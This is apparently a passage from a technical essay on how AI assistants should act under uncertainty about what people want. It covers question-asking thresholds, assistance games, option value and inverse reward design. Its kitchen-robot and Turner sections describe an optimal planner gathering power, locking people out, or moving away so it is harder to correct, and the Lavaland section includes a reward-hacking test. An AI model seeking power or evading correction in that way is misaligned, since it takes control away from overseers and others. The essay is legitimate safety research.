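V(1) = −1 + 0.745 V(2) + 0.255 V(0)

V(0) = −1 + V(1)

Suppose the assistant deletes at a lead of three, so V(3) is 9.40. Solving the equations gives the value of asking at the smaller leads. The last row of the table shows the value of asking once more at a lead of three and then choosing well.

| Lead | Belief in the favoured answer | Delete now | Ask again |
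|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45.00 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.50 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.68 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.40 | 8.58 |

The assistant should therefore ask until the lead is three and then delete. It should not wait longer, because at a lead of three the chance of error is 0.55%, which gives an expected loss of 0.60 points. Even an infallible answer could save no more than that, and each question loses 1 point. At a lead of two, the expected loss is 3.32 points, so more questions can still be worth asking. *Partially Observable MDPs (POMDPs)* (Parr, 2024) gives the intuitive solution as listening until you are confident. In this example, "confident" means a lead of three, and that threshold depends on how many points a question loses and how many an error loses.

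Each answer moves the lead towards the truth by an average of 0.7 (0.85 − 0.15). The final lead is occasionally three the wrong way, so it averages 2.97 towards the truth instead of three. The assistant therefore asks about 4.2 questions on average (2.97/0.7). Its expected return is 5.16 points, compared with 10 for an assistant that already knew what the owner wanted. Questions account for 4.24 of the 4.84 points lost, and the risk of destroying her work accounts for the other 0.60. The risk bound divides the whole 4.84 by the loss of 110, which gives a limit of 4.4%. This is eight times the actual risk, because the bound attributes the points lost on questions to catastrophe as well.

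While it works, the assistant can keep a counter instead of calculating probabilities. It adds one for each answer in favour of A, subtracts one for each answer in favour of B, and deletes a folder when the counter reaches three or minus three. Kaelbling and colleagues automatically extract such a procedure, which they call a plan graph, from the solution to a many-round version of the problem. They warn that there is no known limit on the graph's size relative to the size of the original problem. Parr notes that exact solution methods are practical only for POMDPs with a handful of states, so larger problems need approximate planners, which may stop asking too soon.

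### Higher stakes

If destroying the owner's work loses more than 100 points, the assistant asks for more evidence, but not much more.

| Loss from the wrong deletion | Lead required | Average number of questions | Remaining risk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.55% | 5.16 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.097% | 3.32 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.017% | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 10.0 | 0.0005% | −0.53 |

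Raising the required lead by one adds about 1.4 questions on average and divides the odds of a mistake by 5.67. Four such steps divide the odds by about a thousand, enough to offset a loss a thousand times as large. The average number of questions therefore grows with the logarithm of the stakes, and the remaining risk is roughly inversely proportional to the stakes. Some risk always remains, because no finite number of unreliable answers gives certainty. An assistant that insisted on certainty would keep asking forever and lose a point with each question.

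The return in the last row is negative because the assistant cannot leave both folders alone, just as the original problem has no third door. If it could leave them alone for 0 points, asking questions would be worthwhile only while the loss stayed below about 47,000. Above that, it would leave both folders alone without asking anyone, because the points lost to questions and the expected loss from the remaining risk would add up to more than the 10 points it hopes to earn.

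The penalty for getting a clue can matter as much as the loss. Parr's slides give the example of an unidentified incoming target, where waiting reduces the danger of firing on friendly forces but increases the danger of an attack. In the folder problem, with the loss back at 100, a penalty of 5 points per question lowers the required lead to two. At 20 points, the assistant asks one colleague and does what she says. Above 38.5 points, it guesses, which is still optimal planning but has a 50% chance of causing the disaster.

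The logarithmic result also depends on the colleagues answering independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are all repeating what one of them said. After five unanimous answers, the chance of error is then about 0.35%. Further unanimous answers raise it, because they make a shared source more likely, and after seven it is 0.46%. An assistant that assumed independence would put the chance of error after seven answers at 0.0005% and go ahead with 100,000 points at stake. A single dissenting answer would reassure a careful assistant, because it would rule out the shared source.

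A wrong estimate of reliability does similar damage. If the colleagues are right only 65% of the time but the assistant assumes 85%, it still deletes at a lead of three and destroys the owner's work in 13.5% of cases. An assistant that knew the true figure would wait for a lead of four, ask about 11 questions on average, and still be wrong 7.8% of the time.

### How the horizon changes the rule

An agent with one step left has no use for information, because it will never make another choice. In the tiger problem it may still listen on its last step, but only because listening loses 1 point, while opening a door at random loses 45 on average. If it could do nothing without losing points, it would. With three steps, the assistant can ask two questions and then delete. It deletes if both answers agree, accepting a 3.0% risk of error that it would reduce if it had more time.

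A longer future can make the agent less careful. Kaelbling and colleagues study a repeated version of the game in which the tiger is placed behind a random door after each opening. For the assistant, this is like receiving a new pair of folders from a new owner after every deletion. With discounting, the optimal policy in this version is to open a door at a lead of two instead of three.

The reason is that each question now takes up time as well as losing the assistant a point. Ignoring discounting, an assistant that waits for a lead of two earns 3.99 points per pair of folders and takes 3.68 steps, including the deletion, or 1.08 points per step. Waiting for a lead of three earns more per pair, 5.16 points, but takes 5.24 steps, or 0.98 points per step. The faster policy is better by this measure, although it destroys about eight people's work in every thousand steps, compared with about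 one for the slower policy. If the assistant could not continue after a single mistake, it would also lose all the points it could have earned later, so it would have a reason to wait longer.

The agent slows down again when its clues are less reliable. Kaelbling and colleagues find that when listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent in the repeated game needs a lead of five before it opens a door. Each round now loses points on average, so the agent gains nothing by hurrying to the next one. Cassandra and colleagues instead made the tiger gradually less dangerous. The best policy became to listen only once before choosing, and eventually not to listen at all.

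The result is different when the assistant can reuse what it learns. Suppose one owner has a thousand pairs of folders, the same unknown preference applies to all of them, and the assistant never sees its reward. A wrong conclusion would lose 110,000 points compared with the right one, so the assistant should wait for a lead of seven. It would need about ten questions for the whole job, far fewer than if it asked about each pair separately.

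A long future can also justify a dangerous action taken to learn. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing an accident that loses 1,000 points, and a 50% chance of revealing a better way of working that gains 1 point in every later round. The expected loss is 10 points and the expected gain is half a point per later round, so the test breaks even at 20 rounds. An optimal planner would run the test with a hundred rounds left, but not with five.

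Discounting has the same effect as a limited future. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a discounted return equals the expected undiscounted return in a game that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. If γ is 0.95, the game lasts 20 steps on average, and the test again roughly breaks even. A designer who raises γ to make an agent more far-sighted therefore also raises the risk it will accept in order to learn. With a thousand rounds ahead, the planner would run this test even if the chance of an accident were 49%.

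It would do so only if it had no better source of information. If a person could tell the agent what the test would reveal, and asking lost fewer than the 10 points the test loses on average, the agent would ask, no matter how many rounds remained. The claim that optimal planners explore safely depends on such alternatives. An optimal planner will accept danger when the only way to learn is dangerous and the knowledge is valuable enough.

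### Directed and random exploration

Directed exploration means choosing an action for what it will reveal. Random exploration adds chance to the agent's choices, regardless of what each action might reveal or destroy. Suppose the assistant follows the lead-of-three rule but on one step in ten picks at random among deleting A, deleting B and asking. In about a quarter of cases it deletes a folder before it has finished asking, and half of those deletions are wrong, so the risk of deleting the wrong folder rises from 0.55% to more than 12%.

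People seem to explore in both ways. Psychologists measure this with the Horizon Task, which *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* credits to Wilson and colleagues. Participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines whose average payouts they do not know. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a version in which the experimenters dictate the first four choices and the participant then makes either one free choice or six. In some games, the participant has by then tried one machine once and the other three times, so they would learn more from trying the first machine again.

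An optimal planner with one choice left would ignore that difference. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that participants chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. The value of information predicts this directed exploration. Participants' choices were also less predictable with six left, but the value of information does not predict such random exploration in an agent that can calculate exactly. Consistent with this division, the discounting study found that how people discount future rewards correlates with their directed exploration, which brings benefits only later, but not with their random exploration.

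Randomness does have one advantage for safety engineers. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that if an agent is safe without exploration, adding random actions keeps it safe on average as long as random actions are safe in its environment. Engineers can therefore check the agent and the environment separately. They can't do this when an agent has learned how to explore, because the same policy both explores and pursues the goal. The folder problem would not meet Hubinger's condition, because a single random deletion can destroy the owner's work.

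### Exploring the objective

In a discussion with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, Hubinger raised the concern that an agent explores to get better at the goal it already has. He imagined a program that has learned to look for a green arrow in a maze, when its designers wanted it to reach the end. In a larger maze, it would explore to find the arrow more efficiently. It would have no reason to try both the arrow and the end to see which one its designers meant, so exploring would make it more capable without correcting its goal.

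Shah replied that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore it, and should do so as it explores anything else, by comparing the value of information with what it gives up to get it. This assumes a well-specified probability distribution over objectives. Without one, Shah said, there is no proper way to explore an objective, just as there is no proper way to explore a world without some prior expectation of what it might contain. He saw a need for extra limits on exploration only where an agent might miscalculate the value of information. People could also give the agent the information directly, so that it would not have to explore.

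Hubinger agreed about the value of information but did not think it settled the matter. He doubted that anyone knew what an agent that valued information about its objective would look like, how to produce one, or how to verify that a given agent was one. He was also unsure what the right distribution over objectives would be and how an agent should learn it.

The folder problem supports Shah on the mathematics. The lead of three follows from the belief equation, and the assistant needs no separate instruction to be curious or careful. But the designer supplied the two hypotheses, the even odds, the known rewards and the colleagues who were right 85% of the time. Hubinger was asking where such numbers come from and whether a system produced by training would use them.

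Shah also distinguished two kinds of exploration that are easy to confuse. An agent explores within an episode when it gathers clues about its situation, as the assistant does by asking colleagues. A training algorithm explores across episodes when it makes the agent try different actions to find which score well. The value-of-information argument describes an agent's choices within an episode. It doesn't rule out harm during training, when the algorithm may teach the agent not to delete the wrong folder by having it delete the wrong folder many times.

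Verification is difficult because a program that counts to three and deletes behaves exactly like the optimal planner, although it has no beliefs about the owner and places no value on information. Under the original conditions, an observer could not tell the two apart, however many folders they handled. If the loss rose to 1,000 points and both programs were given the new figure, the planner would wait for a lead of four, but the counter would still delete at three.

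## A kitchen robot that must start before it knows the recipe

The folder assistant could finish asking before it acted, but many jobs have to begin while the person who knows the answer is out of reach. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues imagine a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be contacted. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and any guess is likely to be wrong. All three pies have the same crust, so the best plan is to make the crust, leave the fruit alone until Alice comes home, ask which filling she wants and then add it.

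### When to wait for an answer

Suppose the crust is ready, there is only enough dough for one pie, and Alice will be back tomorrow. Baking an apple pie now earns 10 points if she wants apple and loses 20 if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she wants apple, baking now is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20.

If the robot will never learn anything more, it can either bake now or leave the crust unfilled for 0 points, so it should bake when p is above 2/3, or about 67%. If Alice will answer tomorrow, the robot can wait and bake whichever pie she wants. That earns 10 points a day later, which are worth 9 today with a discount factor of 0.9. Baking now is better only when its expected score, 30p − 20, is more than 9, so p must be above 29/30, or about 97%.

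When p is 80%, baking now is worth 4 points and waiting is worth 9. The robot should wait if it expects an answer and bake if it doesn't, even though its evidence about Alice's taste is the same in both cases.

The risk bound gives the same two limits. The wrong pie is 30 points worse than the right one. Waiting for Alice has a regret of 1 point whatever she wants, so the robot can accept at most a 1/30 risk of baking the wrong pie. If the robot can't expect an answer, the cautious alternative is to bake nothing, which has a regret of 10 points, and the limit rises to 1/3.

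The robot makes the crust early because this saves time under every recipe. If it waited for Alice to return and the pie was ready a day later as a result, the pie would be worth 8.1 points today instead of 9, so making the crust early gains 0.9 points. Starting early can be worthwhile even if the crust might not be needed. If Alice might want a flourless cake instead, and a wasted crust would lose 5 points, the robot should still make the crust as long as the probability that she wants the cake is below about 15%.

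### Why learning the reward first is not enough

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the paper's argument by comparing the robot with a two-module system, a design he calls reward learning. One module estimates what the person wants and passes the estimate to the other, which acts to maximise expected reward. The estimate can be a full probability distribution, so the acting module may have a measure of its uncertainty, but it plans as if it will learn nothing more.

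When the probability of apple is 80%, the acting module bakes at once for an expected 4 points, because its only alternative is an unfilled crust. Making it more cautious does not solve the problem. Shah mentions that such a module could maximise the worst-case reward instead of the average. It would then not bake at 80%, but would earn 0 points instead of the 9 that come from waiting and asking. It would also have no reason to make a crust, since it would never expect to find out what to put in it.

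An assistant that plans its questions and its other actions together can also tell which questions are worth asking. Shah describes a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function before doing anything. It asks when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these answers are facts about her reward function, but only a system that also predicts what it will do can tell that the last one will probably never matter. If the answer would save 1,000 points in an invasion, and the chance of an invasion is one in a million, asking now is worth a thousandth of a point on average. The robot can ask later if an invasion becomes likely.

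The assistant can also learn from what a person does while it is helping her. In Shah's example, a robot is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner would instead watch her make the whole pie and help only the next time. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already modelled this kind of help in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). Their assistant sees everything a person does but not her goal, which could be any dish she might want to cook.

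People often suggested to Shah that a system could alternate between the modules, with perhaps ten steps of learning, then ten of acting. He thinks this fails because the modules still don't share their plans. If an acting phase begins while Alice is out, the acting module will bake the apple pie at 80% confidence because it doesn't account for the learning phase that follows.

Shah's group also proved that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all communication comes before any other action. Removing that restriction cannot lower the best achievable return, because the assistant could still choose to ask everything first. This result compares optimal agents, and Shah says the paper does not address how to build them. It is also not an argument against training on human feedback, which Shah points out could produce a system that behaves in either way.

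### The irreversibility effect

Economists had studied the same choice decades earlier, when they asked whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work Claude Henry published the same year showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to leave the land alone. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the original model with two periods. It assumes that:

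- nobody can undo development;
- the planner knows the benefits of development in the first period but not in the second;
- benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is to develop everything or nothing;
- what the planner learns before the second period does not depend on what it did in the first;
- the planner maximises expected benefits.

Let B(0, θ) be the second-period benefit if the land is still wild and B(1, θ) the benefit if it is developed, where θ is the unknown fact that determines both. A planner that develops now will get B(1, θ) whether or not it learns θ, so news cannot help it. A planner that waits can choose after hearing the news, and gains

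E[ max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)} ] − max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] }

compared with waiting and hearing nothing. This can't be negative, for the same reason that free evidence cannot lower expected return in Good's theorem. The prospect of news makes waiting more attractive and leaves the value of developing now unchanged. A planner that would wait without news will therefore also wait with it, and some planners that would have developed will now wait.

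The gain is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. When the robot is 80% sure of apple, waiting is worth 9 points if Alice answers and 3.6 if she doesn't and the robot then bakes apple, so the quasi-option value is 5.4. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from the ordinary value of information, which compares the best plan with news to the best plan without it and is 9 − 4, or 5 points, here. At 98%, the robot bakes immediately whether or not Alice will answer, so the ordinary value of her answer is zero, but the quasi-option value is still 0.54 points. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) also distinguishes the quasi-option value from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which measures the net value of preservation when learning is possible.

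Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a partly hypothetical case, a remote part of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows that breeders might use to create a perennial crop. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Yet the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so a planner should wait unless the immediate benefits of developing exceed those of preserving by at least that much. Graham-Tomasi (1993) similarly argues in *Quasi-Option Value* that the prospect of better research should lead to more rainforest conservation, even though the research may find that the forests are worth less than people think.

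The condition that learning does not depend on the first action is easy to overlook. Suppose Alice cannot say which pie she prefers until she has eaten one, and the robot will bake her another tomorrow. The robot learns nothing by waiting. Baking today reveals her favourite and makes tomorrow's pie worth 9 points today, so baking is worthwhile whenever 30p − 20 + 9 is positive. The prospect of learning then favours acting, because it lowers the threshold to 37%, from 67% for a robot that learns nothing.

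### When the effect fails

Many irreversible choices are a matter of degree. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considers an agent that chooses an amount x, receives evidence and then makes a further choice. Let J(x, b) be the highest expected utility it can get after choosing x if its belief after the evidence is b. Epstein assumes that J is concave and differentiable in x and that the best x is unique. His theorem concerns the slope of J with respect to x, at the x that is best with the better evidence:

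- if the slope is a convex function of b, better evidence raises the best x or leaves it unchanged;
- if the slope is concave in b, better evidence lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged;
- if it is neither, the direction depends on the evidence.

His example of farms and highways satisfies the convex condition. A planner decides how much farmland to keep, knowing that paving is permanent. Keeping an extra hectare now adds no value if the planner will later want to pave it. Otherwise, its value is linear in the planner's belief. The larger of zero and a linear function is convex, so the planner keeps more farmland when it expects better evidence.

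The prospect of better information can make someone save less, even though saving seems to keep her options open. In Epstein's model, a saver divides her wealth between three periods and may learn something about her uncertain return before she saves for the last one. Her relative risk aversion, α, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to her. Epstein proves that the prospect of better information makes her save more if α is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

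For example, suppose money saved in the second period will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability, while money saved in the first period earns no interest. The saver does not discount the future. If α is 0.5, she initially saves 71.9% of her wealth if she won't learn the return before choosing again, and 73.8% if she will. If α is 2, the prospect of learning lowers her saving from 71.1% to 70.3%. Because she wants steady consumption and expects the information to help her use her later wealth better, she spends more now.

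Economists disagree about how common such failures are. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the failures are rare. They show that conditions other economists had treated as necessary for the effect are only sufficient. They accept the savings case as a real failure but, based on simulations, attribute it to an unwillingness to shift consumption between periods rather than to risk aversion itself. The other failure they discuss involves an unusually shaped benefit function. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect holds whenever the value of information increases with flexibility.

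The all-or-nothing result covers many of the actions that matter most for a planner unsure of its reward, such as shredding a manuscript or baking the only pie. It doesn't guarantee that the planner will use less of a shared supply, such as money or fuel, when it expects to learn more. If a step's reward levels off quickly as the planner uses more of the supply, expecting an answer could lead it to use more before the answer arrives.

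### When the answer comes at an unknown time

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a delayed specification assistance game, in which a person reveals the complete reward function to an assistant at a random time. Until then, the assistant can see the state of the world but cannot learn about its reward. The person's actions do not otherwise affect the world, and the assistant cannot change when the reward function is revealed. Turner and colleagues compare this to preparing an empty restaurant for customers whose orders are not yet known.

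Once the assistant learns the true reward, it follows the best policy for it. The difficult part is what to do beforehand. If the answer comes at time t, the assistant's expected return is

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps i before t. R̄(s) is the reward in state s averaged over the hypotheses. V̄(s) is the best return achievable from s under each hypothesis, averaged in the same way. Turner and colleagues write the second term using a closely related measure that they call POWER, which leaves out the reward in the current state and rescales the rest.

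The formula expresses a trade-off between expected reward now (R̄) and the ability to pursue whatever goal the person reveals later (V̄). While the robot still has the dough and all the fruit, V̄ is 10, because it could bake the right pie under every hypothesis. After it has baked, V̄ is 0. If R̄ is the same in every state, only V̄ affects the robot's choice, and if V̄ is the same in every state, only R̄ does.

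Suppose Alice has the same chance, q, of answering each day. The robot can wait until she does or bake an apple pie at any time.

| Chance of an answer each day | Value of waiting for it | Confidence needed to bake now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.00 | 97% |
| 50% | 8.18 | 94% |
| 10% | 4.74 | 82% |
| 1% | 0.83 | 69% |
| 0% | 0 | 67% |

Even a 10% chance each day of learning the recipe justifies much more caution than no chance at all. As the expected wait grows without limit, the robot's best policy approaches the one that maximises average reward.

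A constant q also makes the problem easier to solve. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant's best policy before the answer is then the best policy in an ordinary MDP with reward (1 − q)R̄(s) + qV̄(s) and discount factor (1 − q)γ, and ordinary MDPs can be solved efficiently. Fern and colleagues show that a hidden goal is in general as hard to handle as a full POMDP, even when the world itself has no randomness. The problem becomes hard again when the assistant has to interpret clues that arrive gradually.

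### Penalties for side effects

Designers have tried to prevent accidental damage by penalising an agent for changing the world. Turner and colleagues show that this resembles the solution to the delayed game. When q is constant, the assistant can behave optimally by maximising

R̄(s) − (q / (1 − q)) × (V̄ after a baseline policy − V̄(s))

with the same discount factor as before. The baseline might be doing nothing. An assistant that breaks something useful lowers V̄(s) and so incurs a penalty. The weight on the penalty depends on how soon the person is likely to correct the assistant. It is 1 when q is 50%, about 0.11 when q is 10%, and about 0.01 when q is 1%.

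The experimenters tested an existing penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in two small grid worlds. AUP gives the agent a set of randomly generated reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. In one world, an agent heading for a goal could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. In the other, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. They let each agent act for ten steps, then scored how well it could do if it switched to a different reward function.

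The AUP agent beat an ordinary agent with no penalty under 780 of 1,000 random reward functions in the crate world, but under only 493 in the other world. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. When the true reward punished the side effect, AUP scored 472 and 495 points more than the ordinary agent in the two worlds. They call this unsurprising, since AUP was designed to pass such tests. When they reversed that reward, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points less, so it had kept nearly all of its ability to pursue both a goal and its opposite.

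The theorems support the general idea of penalising lost options, but they do not prove that AUP is optimal. AUP penalises any change in what the agent could achieve, including an improvement, whereas the exact formula rewards improvements. The choice of baseline also matters for AUP, but it does not affect the best policy under the exact formula, because nothing the assistant does can change what the baseline policy would have achieved. Turner and colleagues add that someone could know which motivation an AI system should have and still not know how to train that motivation into it.

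### Whether keeping options open means gathering power

An agent scores higher under the exact formula if it increases its options by acquiring resources and control, which would help it with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues warn that it may therefore be a bad idea for an agent to maximise its own POWER. An agent that shares the world with people might prevent them from correcting it, or go so far away that they could not easily reach it.

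In the kitchen, this could happen without any hostile goal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a housemate will eat some of the fruit overnight and leave the robot unable to make the right pie. Waiting for Alice is then worth 7.2 points instead of 9. Locking the pantry would restore the 1.8 points, so the robot will lock it if its hypotheses differ only about fillings.

With a better set of hypotheses, the robot leaves the pantry open. If it gives a 10% probability to a hypothesis under which locking people out loses 20 points, the expected loss is 2 points, which is enough to stop it from locking the pantry. An optimal planner does not value options for their own sake, and it weighs the harm of taking them from others. But this protects people only if the designer included that harm in the hypotheses. The protection also weakens as the stakes rise. If the pie were worth 1,000 points, locking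 the pantry would gain 180.

The delayed game assumes that the agent cannot affect when the answer comes, so it can neither avoid correction nor seek it. A planner that modelled its own effect on the timing would have a reason to stay where the answer could reach it. If wandering off reduced the daily chance of an answer from 50% to 10%, the value of waiting would fall from 8.18 points to 4.74.

Designers can also penalise gains in the agent's abilities, as AUP does. Turner and colleagues tried a version that penalised gains but rewarded losses. It behaved exactly like AUP in both grid worlds, so we cannot tell from those worlds which penalty would better restrain an agent with real opportunities to gain power.

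Another approach is to preserve the person's options instead of the agent's. Tiomkin, Kıcıman and colleagues (2020) add to the assistant's objective a measure of human empowerment, the person's ability to control their environment, so the assistant doesn't need to infer the person's goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. Such a robot might clear the counter and set out all three fruits so that Alice could make any pie herself.

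This removes the robot's direct incentive to collect power for itself, but measuring Alice's control doesn't show the robot which pie she wants. The measure also has to specify whose control counts. Locking the pantry would give Alice more choice of fillings but leave the housemate with less to eat, so a robot that measured only Alice's empowerment could still lock it.

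## A robot that meets lava its designer never mentioned

The kitchen robot had a complete list of the pies Alice might want, but a designer's list is rarely complete, and a robot may meet something that its reward function never mentions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for these three kinds of ground and tries it in a training world that contains nothing else. The robot then operates in a test world that also contains lava, which would destroy it. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives through lava whenever that is the shortest way.

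### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot assumes the designer chose this reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training world, but assumes nothing about how well the reward works elsewhere.

The return from a path in Lavaland is a weighted sum. The vector φ counts how much of each terrain the path crosses, the vector w gives each terrain's true weight, and the return is w·φ. Let φ̃ be the average counts for a robot that follows the written reward w̃ in the training world. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write w̃ is then

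P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Σ exp(β w·φ̃′)

where the sum runs over every reward she could have written, and φ̃′ stands for the counts that each would produce. The number β represents how good the robot thinks she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief about w.

Suppose the designer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it over a grass shortcut. The dirt path is worth 8 points to her either way, while the shortcut is worth 6 if she dislikes grass and 9 if she doesn't mind it. She writes the reward that leads to the dirt path. With β at 1, she would do this 88% of the time if she disliked grass and 27% of the time if she didn't, so a robot that started with even odds would now put the probability that she dislikes grass at 77%. With β at 3, that probability is 95%.

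Her choice gives the robot no information about lava. No path in the training world crosses any, so the count for lava is zero in φ̃ and in every φ̃′, and lava's weight drops out of the formula. A designer who feared lava would have been as likely to write this reward as one who wanted the robot to seek it out. As long as the prior treats lava's weight as independent of the other terrains' weights, the robot's belief about it doesn't change.

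The sum in the formula is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those rewards. In the other, the robot learns as if it had watched an expert give β demonstrations of the behaviour the written reward produces.

### The experiments

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experimenters measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the problem:

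- **Side effects.** The robot could recognise lava, but the written reward did not mention it.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test world, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the written reward used only the sensor that mistook lava for the target.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, which she valued at +0.1, −0.2 and +1.
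- **Classifier features.** The designer trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the same three values to its labels.

In the first three versions, robots that inferred the reward entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. The paper's bar charts have a scale that reaches 40% of runs for the first two versions and 80% for the other two. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give lava one of its existing labels, and there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square as the target before the robot started to plan.

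The comparison omits an important case, a robot that combines the inferred belief with ordinary maximisation of expected reward. The literal robot did no inference, and all the robots that did inference also planned risk-aversely. According to the paper's appendix, the missing robot would gain little from its uncertainty, because maximising expected reward under a belief about rewards is the same as maximising the reward averaged over that belief. This is true in Lavaland because the robot receives no further evidence about its reward while it acts.

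### Why an expected-reward planner crosses

Suppose crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 points, and taking a detour is worth −4. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a planner that maximizes expected reward crosses. The planner has represented its uncertainty correctly, but it still has a 50% chance of making the wrong choice.

The planner would take the detour if harmful lava meant a loss of more than 18 points. If the loss is 1,000, for example, crossing is worth −495 on average. The risk bound also rules out crossing in this case. The detour's expected regret is 7 points, because half the time it gives up the 14-point advantage of crossing good lava. Crossing harmful lava is 996 points worse than the detour, so the planner can accept at most a 0.7% risk of it. With the original loss of 10, crossing harmful lava is only 6 points worse than the detour, so the bound is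 above 100% and doesn't limit the risk.

The robot would also avoid crossing blindly if it could ask about the lava first. If asking takes 1 point off its score, the robot ends up with 9 points when the lava is good and −5 when it is harmful, an average of 2. On average, asking scores 6 points more than the detour, and crossing without asking scores 4 more.

The third way is to change the objective. The table compares the options when harmful lava is worth −10.

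| | Cross | Detour | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return if lava is good | 10 | −4 | 9 |
| Return if lava is harmful | −10 | −4 | −5 |
| Average return | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Worst return | −10 | −4 | −5 |
| Largest regret | 6 | 14 | 1 |

A planner that maximises its worst-case return takes the detour. The robots in Lavaland avoided the lava because of this kind of change to the objective, so the experiment does not test the claim that optimal planners explore safely. That claim is about planners that maximise expected return, which explore safely only if their hypotheses include a large enough loss or if they can learn more without giving up too much reward.

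Inverse reward design provides no evidence that lava could cause a heavy loss, because the planner's belief about lava comes entirely from the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, an expected-reward planner treats lava as neutral ground, however wide the prior is. To make the planner careful, the designer would have to build into the prior an assumption that unfamiliar terrain is more likely to be harmful than good, or that the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. If the reward for crossing lava is either +10 or −10, the planner takes the detour only when it puts the probability of harm above 70%.

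### Worst cases and baselines

The robots in Lavaland drew a sample of weights from their belief and planned for the worst of them. A robot can find the worst case for a whole path or for each step separately. Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of ice, and the robot knows that one is worth +10 and the other −10, but not which is which. The path is worth 0 under either hypothesis, so the worst case for the whole path is 0. If the robot finds the worst case for each step, it counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice. The total of −20 is lower than the path's return under any single hypothesis.

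The step-by-step method was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their robots worked from a limited number of sampled hypotheses. For example, with ten samples and five unfamiliar terrains, each independently harmful in half of all hypotheses, there is a 99.5% chance that every terrain is harmful in at least one sample, which is all the step-by-step method needs. There is only a 27% chance that at least one of the ten samples makes all five terrains harmful at once.

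A robot that plans for the worst of its sampled rewards may not be planning for the worst possible one. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell relates this method to Value-at-Risk, a risk measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes. The worst of ten samples falls, on average, at about the 9th percentile, so the robot can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose lava has a 2% chance of being worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth +10. Crossing is worth −10.2 on average, so an expected-reward planner takes the detour. A robot that plans for the worst of ten samples has an 82% chance of drawing no sample in which lava is harmful, and it then crosses, taking a risk that the expected-reward planner avoids.

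Worst-case planning also requires the hypotheses to share a zero point for reward, while expected-reward planning requires only a shared unit. Suppose we add 20 points to every option in the original example under the hypothesis that lava is harmful. The preference under that hypothesis is unchanged, since the detour is still 6 points better than crossing. But crossing is now worth 10 under both hypotheses, while the detour is worth −4 under one and 16 under the other, so the worst-case planner crosses. The expected-reward planner's choice doesn't change, because both options have gained 10 points on average.

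The robot therefore has to compare each option with a baseline. If the baseline is the detour, set to 0 under every hypothesis, crossing is worth 14 or −6, and the robot takes the detour. If the baseline is crossing, the detour is worth −14 or 6, and the robot crosses. The robot chooses the baseline unless another option is better under every hypothesis in the sample, so whoever sets the baseline decides what the robot does when it is unsure.

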